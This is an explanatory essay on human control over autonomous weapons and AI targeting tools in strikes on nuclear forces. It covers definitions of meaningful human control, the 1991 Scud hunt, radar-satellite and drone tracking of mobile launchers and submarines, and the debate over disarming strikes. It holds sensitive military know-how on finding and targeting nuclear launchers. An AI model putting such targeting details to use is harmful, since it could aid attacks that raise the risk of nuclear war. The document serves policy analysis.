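# Human control over autonomous weapons and AI tools in strikes on nuclear forces

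## What counterforce strikes are and what human control over them means

A counterforce strike is an attack, nuclear or conventional, that aims to destroy an opponent's nuclear weapons or the systems that direct them. Strategists contrast it with a countervalue strike, which hits cities and industry. Counterforce targets are missile launchers, submarines, bombers, warning radars and command posts. These are nuclear-linked targets, meaning that a state's nuclear force depends on them. During the Cold War, planners mostly assumed that destroying them would take nuclear warheads. Accurate conventional missiles, drones and cyber operations now threaten some of them too. Artificial intelligence (AI) helps find the targets, guide the weapons and advise the people who decide.

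Governments and scholars broadly agree that humans should keep control over decisions of this kind, but there is much less agreement on what a human has to know, do or be able to prevent to have that control.

### Why a threat to nuclear forces tempts both sides to fire first

Nuclear deterrence rests on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an attack. An attacker who expects enough submarines or launchers to survive and fire back has little to gain from striking first. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, defines strategic stability as the absence of incentives to use nuclear weapons first or to build up a nuclear force. Better counterforce weapons can create both incentives.

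If a state owns 100 mobile launchers and its rival has a 90 per cent chance of finding and destroying each one, independently of the rest, ten survive on average, and the chance that none survives is about 1 in 38,000. If the rival's chance rises to 99 per cent, one launcher survives on average, and the chance that none does is better than one in three. In practice the launchers' fates are not independent, since blinding one satellite could save a dozen at once. Still, the arithmetic explains why states watch their rivals' sensors so nervously. A gain of nine percentage points can turn an attack that invites near-certain retaliation into one that a desperate leader might gamble on.

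Both sides may be tempted to strike first. The stronger state may hope to escape or reduce retaliation by striking before its rival disperses its forces. The weaker state may want to fire before its weapons are destroyed. Each can work out the other's reasoning, so a leader who would rather wait has to worry that the other will strike. Su and colleagues see the greater strain on the state with the smaller or less advanced arsenal, whose doubts about its own retaliatory forces could increase its temptation to strike first.

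Such a state can build more weapons or move them around. It can also adopt launch on warning, which means firing its nuclear missiles after sensors detect an attack but before it lands. The US government tends to call its own version "launch under attack", in which several independent sensors supply the warning. Su and colleagues find that term misleading because American missiles would launch before any incoming warhead exploded. Yang Chengjun, a retired senior colonel of China's rocket force, has said that China can also retaliate before an enemy's nuclear weapons land.

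Under launch on warning, a state fires its silo-based missiles before an incoming counterforce strike can destroy them. This makes the state dependent on nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the people and systems that warn of attack, support the decision and carry the order. A false alarm may then start a nuclear war, and a conventional missile that hits a warning radar may look like the start of one. Faster processing with AI could give leaders more minutes to think, as Su and colleagues acknowledge, but fear of missing a stealthy or very fast strike may push states to automate more of the warning chain.

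### The stages of a counterforce mission

A counterforce mission can be divided into seven stages. Armed forces divide missions differently, but the work in each stage has to be done, and software can be used in almost all of them.

| Stage | What has to happen | Where software can enter |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Detect an object that may be a launcher, submarine, radar or command post | Sifting satellite images, radar returns, sonar and intercepted signals |
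| Identify | Establish what the object is, and whether it is a decoy | Matching shapes and signals against known examples |
| Track | Keep hold of its position until a weapon can arrive | Combining sensors, predicting movement |
| Decide | Weigh whether to attack, with what, and how the opponent may respond | Ranking targets, comparing options, forecasting reactions |
| Authorise | A person with the legal power to do so orders the strike | Checking that the order is genuine and transmitting it |
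| Attack | The weapon travels to the target and hits it | Planning the route, steering, evading defences, picking the target at the end of the flight |
| Assess | Judge the damage and whether to strike again | Comparing images from before and after |

Much of this reliance on computers is old. *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015), a paper for the Center for a New American Security, describes ordinary air strikes on fixed targets. Lawyers, staff officers and commanders approve the target, a pilot flies the mission, and sensor pods and computers supply everything the pilot knows about the target's location before releasing the weapon. In air-to-air combat beyond visual range, a computer on the missile steers it after launch. AI expands the role of software in the earlier stages, where it sifts far more data than a staff could and turns the results into recommendations.

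Deciding and authorising should have separate rows because different people often do them. According to Su and colleagues, US military commands nominate, vet and select the facilities that nuclear weapons would strike, the defense secretary approves the plans, and only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons. In India, an executive council provides advice and only a political council can authorise nuclear use. A tool that ranks targets for the advisers may determine what the authorising person sees, even though it has no part in the authorisation itself.

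Errors at one stage also carry over into later ones. If software labels a truck as a conventional missile launcher when it carries nuclear missiles, the officer who approves the strike makes a real decision but is mistaken about the target. Such errors are a greater risk when there is little time to identify the target. Missile silos don't move, so analysts can find and identify them years in advance and check their work. With a mobile launcher, a crew may have to complete the first five stages before it drives away.

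### Autonomous weapons, decision-support tools and the loop

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. This follows the US Department of Defense's 2023 definition, which also covers weapons that an operator supervises and can override. Lundgren and Wood (2026) point out in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* that a definition this broad includes systems that armies have used for decades, such as missile interceptors, missiles that home on radar signals, and even landmines.

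A group of government experts that meets in Geneva under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed on a similar definition in 2026. It covers only lethal systems, meaning those that can engage a target in a way that results in loss of life. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) called the draft's wording workable and warned states not to weaken it. Lundgren and Wood think the lethality clause excludes very little, since even debris from an intercepted missile can kill people.

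The British Ministry of Defence for years used a much narrower definition, reserving the word "autonomous" for systems that can understand a commander's higher-level intent. *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (Amoroso and Tamburrini, 2021) objects that no existing or foreseeable weapon meets that definition, which would make the whole debate premature. The broad definition is more useful for nuclear-linked targets, because even a quite simple weapon can hit something important. The paper gives the example of Israel's Harpy NG, a munition that circles over an area for up to nine hours and attacks the enemy radars it detects, without anyone having to approve the particular radar.

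A decision-support tool is software that detects, ranks or recommends, and leaves the decision to a person. An autonomous weapon may use much the same code. A program that recognises launchers is a decision-support tool when it marks them on an analyst's screen, but part of an autonomous weapon when it is installed in a missile and allowed to choose which launcher to strike.

Writers usually describe the human's place by reference to a loop. With a human *in* the loop, the system cannot attack until a person approves the specific target. With a human *on* the loop, the system acts by itself and a person can intervene to stop it. With the human *out* of the loop, nobody intervenes after activation. Amoroso and Tamburrini use a finer scale, which they adapted from the computer scientist Noel Sharkey:

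1. A human selects the target and initiates the attack.
2. A program suggests alternative targets and a human chooses among them.
3. A program selects the target and a human must approve it.
4. A program selects and attacks, while a human supervises and can abort.
5. A program selects and attacks on the basis of goals that humans set beforehand.

A human is in the loop at levels 1 to 3, on the loop at level 4, and out of the loop at level 5. The phrase "in the loop" therefore covers different degrees of human judgment. A person who compares three candidate targets at level 2 has to think about the differences between them, while a person at level 3 sees one candidate and a request for approval, and may simply say yes. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, could reduce that approval to a formality.

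### How "meaningful human control" got its content

Article 36, a British campaign group, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in a 2013 paper on the UK's policy towards autonomous weapons. The paper set three requirements, which Horowitz and Scharre summarise as information, action and accountability. The operator and the planners need adequate information about the target area, the reason for proposing a particular object as a target, the mission's aims and the weapon's effects. A human must take a positive action to start the attack. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must answer for the outcome.

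In a 2016 briefing, *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, Roff and Richard Moyes of Article 36 derived the idea from two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control. The second is that a person who presses a "fire" button whenever a computer prompts it, without understanding why, is not really in control. Article 36 wanted control "over individual attacks", so approving a whole campaign would not be enough. Roff and Moyes added that control has to begin long before an attack, in design and training, and continue afterwards through accountability.

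Horowitz and Scharre worked in the other direction and started from how armed forces already fight. They used a similar image of empty control: a person sits in a room and presses a button each time a light bulb comes on, and each press fires a weapon. A human has fired it, but has judged nothing. To separate this person from a pilot who relies on sensors and still exercises judgement, they proposed three components:

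- Operators make informed, conscious decisions about the use of weapons.
- They have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that the action is lawful.
- Designers and testers have made the weapon controllable, and its operators have proper training.

Horowitz and Scharre's list leaves out any means of recalling the weapon. In 2014, the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of researchers, had asked for a means of rapidly suspending or aborting an attack, and for "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area. Horowitz and Scharre replied that people have used weapons without such awareness since at least the catapult, and that nobody can recall a thrown stone. They argued that a standard that outlaws most weapons in history cannot identify what is new about autonomy. Their argument is fair for a thrown stone but weaker for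 a drone that searches for hours, because the facts that justified its launch may change during the search.

Amoroso and Tamburrini assign humans three roles in controlling autonomous weapons. As a "fail-safe actor", the human prevents a malfunctioning weapon from hitting civilians or causing excessive damage. As an "accountability attractor", the human is someone a court can hold responsible if the weapon breaks the law. As a "moral agency enactor", the human ensures that a person rather than a machine makes the decisions that affect life, bodily integrity and property.

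They doubt that one formula could secure these roles for every weapon, so they use "if-then" rules, which assign one of the five levels based on what the weapon is for, where it will operate and how it works. Levels 1 and 2 apply by default, and states may agree on exceptions. Level 4 may suit purely defensive systems that shoot down incoming missiles and shells. Level 3 may suit attacks on targets that humans chose in advance, where the operator only has to confirm that nothing relevant has changed. They rule out level 5 unless the weapon's operating time and area are so limited that its targeting decisions can still be traced to a person.

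They find support in the history of the British Brimstone missile. In one mode, the missile searches for targets inside an area the operator has set. The rules of engagement in Afghanistan did not permit that mode, so the Royal Air Force had the missile modified to let a human select the target with a laser.

The model gives an odd result for nuclear forces because its exceptions depend on the danger to civilians. Amoroso and Tamburrini would also allow level 3 where no civilians are present, such as in deserts or on the high seas. A submarine on patrol or a launcher in empty country could therefore qualify for a lighter standard than a tank in a town, even though destroying the submarine may do more to bring about a nuclear war. They do note that human control would slow attacks to a pace people can follow and guard against runaway exchanges between machines, but none of their rules depend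 on these benefits.

The UN Secretary-General collected governments' views in 2024 in the United Nations' *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024), also known by its document number, A/79/88. Klare and Liang (2024), in *Guterres Calls for Autonomous Weapons Controls*, count the views of 73 states and 33 civil society organisations in it. Several states held that nominal human input, which does not materially affect how the system selects or attacks a target, is not enough. The elements of control that states put forward read more like a job description than a principle. Humans should keep:

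- sufficient information about the weapon and its surroundings to comply with international law
- the ability to exercise the judgement that the law of war requires
- the ability to limit the types of tasks and targets
- the ability to limit how long, how widely and on what scale the weapon operates
- the ability to change its objective or mission
- the ability to interrupt or deactivate it

This is a non-binding digest of opinions. Some of them conflicted with the whole exercise, including a view that no single standard should describe human control. Su and colleagues report that Russia considers the word "meaningful" inappropriate. According to the peace organisation WILPF, the US delegation in Geneva has refused even the term "human control".

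The Geneva experts' draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (CCW GGE on LAWS, 2025), called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The wording they later settled on, "control and human judgment", no longer attaches "human" to "control". Greece's delegate said in a United Nations transcript that Greece preferred the earlier version but could support the change because the text makes clear that humans exercise the control. The group's chair told delegates preparing for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention* that the group had adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that the 128 member states could not agree at the November conference on a mandate to negotiate a binding instrument.

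### Four questions to ask of any case

With no agreed definition to apply, it is more productive to ask what the people involved could actually do. The proposals overlap enough to yield four questions:

1. Who chose the target, and on what information?
2. What limits bound the weapon?
3. Who could stop it?
4. Who answers for it?

The question about choice combines Article 36's demand for information with the conscious decision in Horowitz and Scharre's list. It shows that a person who just presses a button when a light bulb comes on lacks meaningful control. The question about limits covers the restrictions on targets, time, area and scale that governments listed in 2024. It also covers testing and training, since a limit means little if the weapon does not behave as its operators expect. Nearly every definition of human control includes accountability.

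The proposals differ on stopping a system. Governments listed the power to interrupt it, but Horowitz and Scharre denied that control requires this power once a weapon is in flight. Answering "nobody" to the third question is therefore not an automatic failure, but the choice of target and the limits then matter more, because no one can correct a mistake later.

Officers can attack a radar by studying the site, approving its coordinates and firing a cruise missile that flies only to that point. They may not be able to recall it, but they know what they chose, and the commander who signed the order cannot plausibly blame the software. If they instead release a munition like the Harpy NG over a wide area to suppress air defences, they choose only a region and a kind of signal. If the munition then hits a radar that warns of nuclear attack, the commander can say, perhaps truthfully, that no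 one meant to hit it, but the attacked state has still lost part of its nuclear warning system.

### Controlling one's own launch and controlling attacks on a rival's forces

Discussions of AI and nuclear weapons often fail to distinguish a state's control over the launch of its own nuclear weapons from its control over the weapons, often conventional, that it uses against another state's nuclear forces. Most official statements on the subject concern nuclear launch.

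US policy sets different standards of human control for nuclear and conventional weapons. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. For autonomous and other advanced conventional weapons, the Defense Department asks that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which Su and colleagues describe as a lower bar. The conventional standard would apply to a non-nuclear missile fired at a rival's nuclear launcher. A state could therefore keep a person in the loop for every nuclear launch and still send an autonomous drone to hunt for an opponent's launchers. States without nuclear weapons can also send such drones, and a promise about nuclear launches would not cover them.

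The people who make the decision may differ too. The head of government or a small council generally decides on nuclear use, while someone much lower in the chain of command can order a conventional strike. Horowitz and Scharre describe pilots who decide for themselves, in very little time, whether to attack a threat that emerges during a mission. If that threat is a launcher whose missile could carry a nuclear warhead, a junior officer may be making a decision with nuclear consequences under rules that weren't written for it.

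Some states' doctrines allow them to use nuclear weapons even if they have not been attacked with them. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review allowed for a nuclear response to "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks". North Korea's 2022 law provides for pre-emptive nuclear use in the event of an attack, even by a state without nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Russia widened its doctrine to cover aggression by a non-nuclear state backed by a nuclear-armed one. Leaders facing a conventional counterforce strike might therefore have to decide within minutes whether to respond with nuclear weapons. They would probably be unable to tell whether a person or a program had picked the target.

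## Finding and tracking mobile missiles and submarines

A person or a program can pick a nuclear launcher as a target only after it has been found, and for most of the nuclear age finding it was the hard part. Unlike silos, road-mobile launchers (heavy trucks that carry, raise and fire a missile) and missile submarines survive because an attacker doesn't know where they are. Bombers lose that protection when they are parked at a known airfield, as Ukraine's drone attack on Russian bombers in June 2025 showed.

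### The Scud hunt of 1991

In January 1991, during the Gulf War, Iraq began firing Scud missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia. Most senior American air commanders thought little of the Scud, which one of them, Lieutenant General Charles Horner, called "a lousy weapon". According to a later Department of Defense account, leaders in Washington worried more about the diplomatic fallout, and US forces came under enormous pressure to find the mobile launchers.

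The forces hunting Scuds in Iraq had advantages that nobody attacking Russia or China would have. Their aircraft operated over Iraq for weeks, and US warning satellites detected the heat of missile launches. By the end of the war, allied aircraft had flown 2,493 sorties against Scud targets, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Scud War, Round Two*. Aircrews reported striking about 100 mobile launchers. The official post-war survey of the air campaign concluded that most of these, and possibly all, were decoys, other vehicles or objects that looked like Scuds to the sensors. According to the magazine's *Scud War, Round Three*, a critic named Miller went further and wrote that the raids did not destroy a single mobile launcher.

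Iraq used simple methods to hide its launchers. According to SOF News' *Desert Storm*, crews camouflaged them, often moved them at night and drove to a new hiding place as soon as they had fired. They also set out decoy vehicles good enough to draw aircraft away. The launchers' electronic emissions weren't distinctive enough to identify them. British and American commandos did better in at least one case, when they found nine launchers under a bridge on the highway from Baghdad to Amman.

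In these attacks, aircrews judged that an object was a launcher and released the weapon themselves, which is close to the most human control anyone in the autonomous weapons debate asks for. Their judgments were still mostly wrong because they lacked good information about what was below them. Such mistakes wasted bombs and flying hours in Iraq, but in an attack on a nuclear force they would leave real launchers available for retaliation.

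### Lieber and Press on the end of easy hiding

In 2017 the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued that hiding nuclear weapons had become much harder. They summarised the argument in the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*. States protect their nuclear weapons by hardening them (putting them in reinforced silos and bunkers), concealing them and having many of them. Lieber and Press think all three methods have weakened.

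By their estimate, a warhead from a US submarine had about a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90 per cent chance in 2017. If an attacker fires two warheads at each of 200 silos, and each warhead succeeds or fails independently, about 166 silos survive on average at the old accuracy and two at the new one. Arsenals have also shrunk since the Cold War, so an attacker has fewer targets to hit.

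Lieber and Press compare the Scud hunt with the tools the United States had for the same task in 2017, including better radar satellites, drones, sensors left on the ground, equipment that collects many more kinds of signal, and faster processing. They also point out that concealment sometimes failed even during the Cold War, because the United States trailed every Soviet missile submarine on patrol during parts of it.

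The argument about concealment is weaker than the one about silos. A silo's chance of survival depends fairly directly on a warhead's accuracy, while a mobile launcher's depends on its crew, who can change their habits once they learn how the other side searches. Lieber and Press themselves call finding mobile forces "a major challenge". The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) describes mobile missiles and the hunt for them as two systems that evolve together. Comparing the search methods of 2017 with the hiding methods of 1991 therefore leaves out the changes in how mobile forces hide.

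### How radar, drones and software could find a launcher

A search would begin in peacetime around the launchers' garrisons. Analysts can map the roads leading out, the bridges strong enough for a loaded launcher and the places where crews practise. Satellites with ordinary cameras can do much of this, but they need daylight and fairly clear skies. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, estimate that these conditions hold over land about 30 per cent of the time. Using a year of hourly weather records for two American submarine bases and two bomber bases, they found that such satellites could observe all four at once less than 1 per cent of the time.

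Radar works at night and through cloud. Synthetic aperture radar combines the echoes a satellite collects as it moves along its orbit, so that a small antenna produces an image as sharp as a huge one would. Ground moving target indication detects moving vehicles by the Doppler shift, the change in an echo's frequency when an object moves towards or away from the radar. This is difficult from orbit because the satellite travels at about 27,000 km/h and a truck's movement adds very little to the shift, but Canada's RADARSAT-2 satellite has detected passenger vehicles moving as slowly as 8 km/h.

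Operators need both kinds of radar in turn to follow a launcher. When the launcher drives out of its garrison, the moving-target radar detects an object moving on a road but gives little indication of what it is. A detailed radar image can reveal the object's shape and size. If the launcher then stops in a shed, it no longer produces the shift that the moving-target radar relies on, and an image may show only a roof. Satellites that intercept radio signals may help at this point, because several of them together can triangulate a transmitter's position if the crew transmits.

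All this produces far more data than analysts can review, so software has to do the first sorting. The software is typically a neural network, a program whose developers use large numbers of labelled images to adjust its internal weights until it classifies new images correctly. The US military's Project Maven, launched in 2017, applied neural networks to drone video from Iraq and Syria, and another US military research effort has tried to use them to detect preparations for missile launches by North Korea and others.

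This sorting is hard because harmless trucks far outnumber launchers. Suppose a country has 100 launchers and 200,000 large trucks, and the software correctly labels 99 per cent of each. It finds 99 launchers but also flags 2,000 ordinary trucks, so fewer than one alarm in twenty is real. Even if it mislabels only one truck in a thousand, it flags 200 trucks, and about two alarms in three are false. An officer who must approve each target would mostly be reviewing false alarms, under time pressure and with little evidence beyond the image that misled the software.

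Drones could get a closer look. Large ones such as the American Global Hawk have carried both kinds of radar, but they can't fly over a rival's territory in peacetime, and air defences threaten them in war. Large numbers of smaller drones might get through, with satellites directing them to the right stretch of road. A drone that finds a launcher can circle and watch it and, if armed, attack it. Fetter and Sankaran think autonomous vehicles guided by satellite updates could in principle identify, track and target launchers in this way.

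### Satellites in 2025 and 2026

Cost used to be the main obstacle. In 2007 the US Congressional Budget Office studied a system of 21 large radar satellites for tracking mobile launchers. According to Fetter and Sankaran's summary, the system would have cost $33–46 billion to design and build, and about as much again to run for 20 years. Even under the most optimistic assumptions, it could have watched fairly fast-moving targets in a given area only 40 to 67 per cent of the time. Producing images with one-metre resolution 75 per cent of the time would have required 88 satellites, and each additional satellite would have cost about $1 billion.

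Radar satellites have since become much smaller and cheaper. The Finnish company ICEYE builds 85-kilogram ones for $5–10 million each. Each can survey only about a hundredth as much ground as one of the large, billion-dollar satellites in the 2007 study, so matching the coverage of one large satellite would take about a hundred small ones, at a total of $500 million to $1 billion before launch. But a hundred satellites spread around the Earth would pass over any one road far more often than a single satellite can.

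The National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which runs US spy satellites, has taken the same approach. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *NRO's Proliferated Satellite Constellation Outperforming Expectations* reports a December 2025 talk by the agency's deputy director, Major General Chris Povak. The agency had put nearly 200 small satellites in orbit since 2024, cutting the time between collecting and distributing data from hours to "single digit" minutes. Povak expected it to fall to seconds. With so many satellites and customers, he said, the days of "people in the loop, on the loop, doing manual processes" were over. He was talking about running satellites and handling their data, not approving attacks, but the people who approve attacks would see whatever that automated process delivers.

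*NRO Confirms Its LEO-Based Constellation Supports GMTI Mission* (Machi 2026) reported that by May 2026 the constellation had grown to hundreds of satellites and was helping to track moving ground targets. A Space Force spokesperson told Breaking Defense (2025) that the first satellites designed mainly for this purpose would not launch until 2028. Congress provided $719 million for research and development in fiscal 2026 and moved some further money into buying satellites, according to Defense Daily's *Space GMTI Partially Moves To Procurement Funding Account*. In September 2026, Aviation Week's *USSF Preps First Space Surveillance Squadron Before New MTI Launches* reported that the Space Force had set up its first operational unit for tracking moving targets from space.

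How well these methods would work against a launcher whose crew is trying to hide is secret. The most direct public estimate comes from *Hide and Seek* (MacDonald, 2021), a doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that simulated radar satellite constellations and the attacks they could support. It found that tracking mobile launchers would require at least 50 satellites and cost a few hundred billion dollars. The United States now has more than 50 satellites in orbit, but they carry a mixture of payloads and many may not carry radar. MacDonald doubted that such systems would threaten mobile missiles mainly because cheap countermeasures work against them, and adding satellites does not solve that problem.

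### How delay creates pressure to delegate

Suppose a satellite spots a launcher moving at 40 km/h and then loses it. After 30 minutes the launcher may be anywhere within 20 km of its last known position, an area of about 1,260 square kilometres. After 5 minutes the radius is only 3.3 km and the area about 35 square kilometres. The area grows with the square of the delay, so waiting six times as long means searching 36 times as much ground. Roads reduce the area to search. If the launcher were on a single road without turnings, it would be somewhere along a 40 km stretch after 30 minutes, or a stretch of less than 7 km after 5 minutes.

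An attacker with nuclear warheads could try to destroy everything in the circle. If one warhead could destroy any launcher within 3 km of its explosion, three would cover the smaller circle. The larger one would need at least 45, and more in practice because the blast areas have to overlap. Fetter and Sankaran reach similar numbers for a real attack, with up to a dozen warheads for a launcher confined to one road and at least several dozen if it can use several roads or leave them. A conventional missile destroys a much smaller area, so it needs either a recent position for the launcher or the means to search for it.

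The delay between the sighting and the impact includes the time it takes for software to process the data, a person to check the result, someone to authorise the strike, and the weapon to fly. Long-range ballistic missiles take 20 to 40 minutes, and cruise missiles may take hours. If the flight takes 30 minutes, a five-minute human check enlarges the search area by about a third, from 1,260 to 1,710 square kilometres. The same check quadruples the area, from 35 to 140 square kilometres, if the weapon is a drone five minutes away, so the temptation to skip it is greatest when the weapon is close.

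A nearby drone can also keep watching the launcher while a person decides, so the search area doesn't grow. This works only while the drone can send its pictures back. Once the defender jams the link, the operators have to either let the launcher go or let the drone decide alone, a choice they will probably have programmed into the drone before the mission.

Operators could send a long-range missile new coordinates during its flight if the target moved, but the United States has not equipped its nuclear missiles to receive them, because an adversary might interfere with the signal or even divert the warhead. Its ballistic warheads can't manoeuvre anyway after they separate from the missile, about ten minutes into the flight. A missile with its own sensor and recognition software doesn't need the vulnerable link, but the commander then authorises an area and a description of a launcher instead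 of specific coordinates, and the software selects the vehicle that fits.

### Why a disarming strike is still hard

Faster weapons and fewer human checks may improve the odds against each launcher. A disarming strike has to succeed against all of them. If the outcomes are independent, as in the earlier example, the chance that none of *n* launchers survives is *pⁿ*, where *p* is the chance of destroying each one. For 100 launchers this gives:

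| Chance of destroying each launcher | Launchers that survive on average | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 5 | 0.6% |
| 0.99 | 1 | 37% |
| 0.999 | 0.1 | 90% |

An attacker with a 95 per cent chance of destroying each launcher, far better than was achieved in the 1991 Gulf War, would still have a 99.4 per cent chance of missing at least one in a force of 100. The attacker must find, identify, track and hit each launcher, and if each step succeeds 99 per cent of the time, the combined chance is only about 96 per cent. Automating the human checks might raise the chance per launcher from 90 to 95 per cent. That would halve the expected number of survivors, but the attacker would still not be safe from retaliation and would have taken on the risks of automation.

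Missile defences can partly compensate for launchers that the attacker fails to destroy. Suppose that each surviving launcher fires one missile and that the attacker's defences stop 80 per cent of them. Each launcher then has a 1 per cent chance (0.05 × 0.2) of surviving and getting its missile through, and the chance that no missile arrives rises from 0.6 per cent to 37 per cent. This is one reason a state with mobile missiles worries about its rival's interceptors as well as its satellites.

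The assumption of independence matters a great deal. A tracking system might instead have a 95 per cent chance of working perfectly against every launcher and a 5 per cent chance of failing against all of them, perhaps because the defender has found a disguise that defeats the software. On average five launchers would still survive, as before, but there would be a 95 per cent chance that none did and a 5 per cent chance that the attacker faced the whole force. An attacker could hardly know in advance how far its failures would be linked. As Fetter and Sankaran note, the defender may never practise its full set of countermeasures in peacetime, so nobody can test the software against them.

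### Following missile submarines

Radar satellites are much less useful for finding submarines, which have a whole ocean to hide in. According to Fetter and Sankaran, a shallow, fast submarine raises surface waves of 10 to 20 centimetres, which a satellite might detect if its operators already knew where to point it. The satellite's resolution is about ten times worse when it scans large areas. A submarine moving at 5 knots (about 9 km/h) at a depth of 100 metres produces no detectable waves.

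Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, is more hopeful about satellites. He proposes adding laser sensors, which he says could detect submarines at depths of up to 200 metres in clear weather. That seems optimistic, because seawater absorbs and scatters even blue-green light, which penetrates it best. But he too thinks that satellites would detect submarines only occasionally, and that only underwater drones could track them consistently.

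Trailing a submarine from its base avoids the problem of searching the ocean for it. Submarines leave from known bases, often through narrow waters, and a drone could wait outside for one to pass. It could then follow using passive sonar, which listens for the submarine's noise, or active sonar, which sends out pulses of sound and listens for the echoes. Active sonar works better against a quiet submarine but alerts its crew that something is following. During the Cold War the United States used crewed submarines for trailing, but these are expensive and few. Drones might be cheap enough to assign several to each missile submarine.

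These drones would have trouble keeping up, though, because their batteries allow only short sprints, while a nuclear-powered submarine can run fast for weeks. The submarine's crew can also release decoys, call on escorts or lead the drone into home waters. If a submarine moving at 20 knots breaks contact for an hour, it may be anywhere in an area of about 4,300 square kilometres. A surface vessel can carry more fuel and keep a satellite link, but the other side can easily see it. The US research agency DARPA launched a prototype submarine-tracking vessel, *Sea Hunter*, in 2016, though it designed the vessel to follow diesel-electric submarines.

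Poor communication limits human control of underwater drones. Seawater absorbs ordinary radio signals within a short distance. Very-low-frequency radio reaches perhaps a few tens of metres down, but it carries little data and needs huge transmitters on shore, so a drone can receive a short order but can't reply. Sound travels further, but at only about 1,500 metres per second, so a message to a ship 150 km away takes 100 seconds. The message may not arrive, and sending it may reveal the drone. A submarine can steer some torpedoes through a wire, but a drone can't trail a wire on a patrol that lasts for weeks. To send a full report, the drone has to come near the surface or release a buoy, and it may lose its target while doing so.

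Nobody can continuously supervise a submerged drone, with live information and the power to stop it at any moment until its weapon strikes, so humans would have to make their decisions at other points. Whether a weapon without a communications link can count as controlled at all is disputed.

Keeping the drone unarmed preserves the most control. It follows the submarine and reports its position, and a person then authorises an attack by a crewed ship, submarine or aircraft. This delays the attack. Half an hour after the report, a submarine moving at 5 knots may be anywhere in an area of about 67 square kilometres. That is a much smaller search than the one for launchers, and navies know how to carry it out.

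An armed drone could instead wait for a coded order to attack. A person would still decide when to attack, but would rely on the drone's last report, which might be days old. Since then the drone could have lost the missile submarine and begun following another vessel. A commander could reduce this danger by requiring the drone to surface and confirm its target before any order becomes valid, but this would make attacks slower and easier to detect.

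The riskiest arrangement is to order the drone in advance to attack when certain conditions occur. If the drone needs a further order before it fires, a broken transmitter on shore would only disable it, but if it is designed to attack unless told not to, the same fault could lead it to sink a nuclear-armed submarine in peacetime. An attacker seeking surprise would favour the drone that attacks by default, since a disarming strike has to hit every submarine at nearly the same time as the launchers and silos on land.

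### The dispute over whether AI makes a disarming strike feasible

American and Chinese analysts worry about different parts of their forces. Su and colleagues describe Christenson's 2024 paper for Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory. Christenson warns that AI, quantum computing, better sensors and autonomous systems could expose America's missile submarines, and recommends building road-mobile missiles as a reserve. Peters (2024), in *It Is Time to Make the Next Generation of America's ICBMs Road-Mobile*, makes a similar case for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. But Su and colleagues also cite work from Tsinghua University which suggests that China and Russia fear for their own road-mobile launchers, which better American tracking might one day threaten.

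The two positions are mostly compatible, because the United States may be better at finding Chinese launchers than China would be at finding American ones. But the US military has not solved the problem of mobile launchers either. *Mobile Nuclear Posture, CONUS Deployment Constraints, and Movement Security*, an Air University research topic, says that rivals' mobile missiles make every step from finding a target to assessing the damage a problem for the United States, and asks whether the country should build mobile missiles of its own.

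Pimpale makes the most ambitious case that AI could make disarming strikes practical. He thinks they have been impractical mainly because they cost too much. Stopping a $1 million missile with a $10 million interceptor puts the defender at a disadvantage, but the defender would gain the advantage if AI-assisted engineering cut the interceptor's price to $100,000 while the rival's missile still cost $1 million. By the mid-2030s, he argues, a country with a large lead in AI could afford satellite constellations, underwater drones and tens of thousands of interceptors in space at the same time.

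Pimpale's assumption that AI can take over much of the design work is more plausible than the tenfold fall in costs, which is harder to derive from his own evidence. In the accounts of the two launch companies he uses, research and development makes up 28 to 48 per cent of spending, and administration and sales another 21 or 22 per cent. If AI eliminated all of that spending, costs would fall to between a third and a half of their present level, and the rest of the saving would have to come from production. Pimpale argues that many components are expensive mainly because of their own development and testing. For example, a star tracker, which a satellite uses to work out its orientation, may cost over $100,000 even though its parts cost a few thousand. His argument is plausible for specialised electronics, but he gives no comparable figures for the other parts of production.

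He also devotes only a sentence or two to finding mobile launchers, and says that the radar constellation for finding submarines would also reveal them. The sceptics' best evidence is about the difficulty of finding these launchers. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on a mobile missile whose launcher looked like an ordinary semi-trailer truck and weighed about as much as a loaded one. Fetter and Sankaran conclude that it would have been indistinguishable from the hundreds of thousands of ordinary semi-trailers on Soviet roads, even in the sharpest satellite image. They add that AI could help the side hiding its missiles by generating false radio traffic for hundreds of cheap decoy transmitters.

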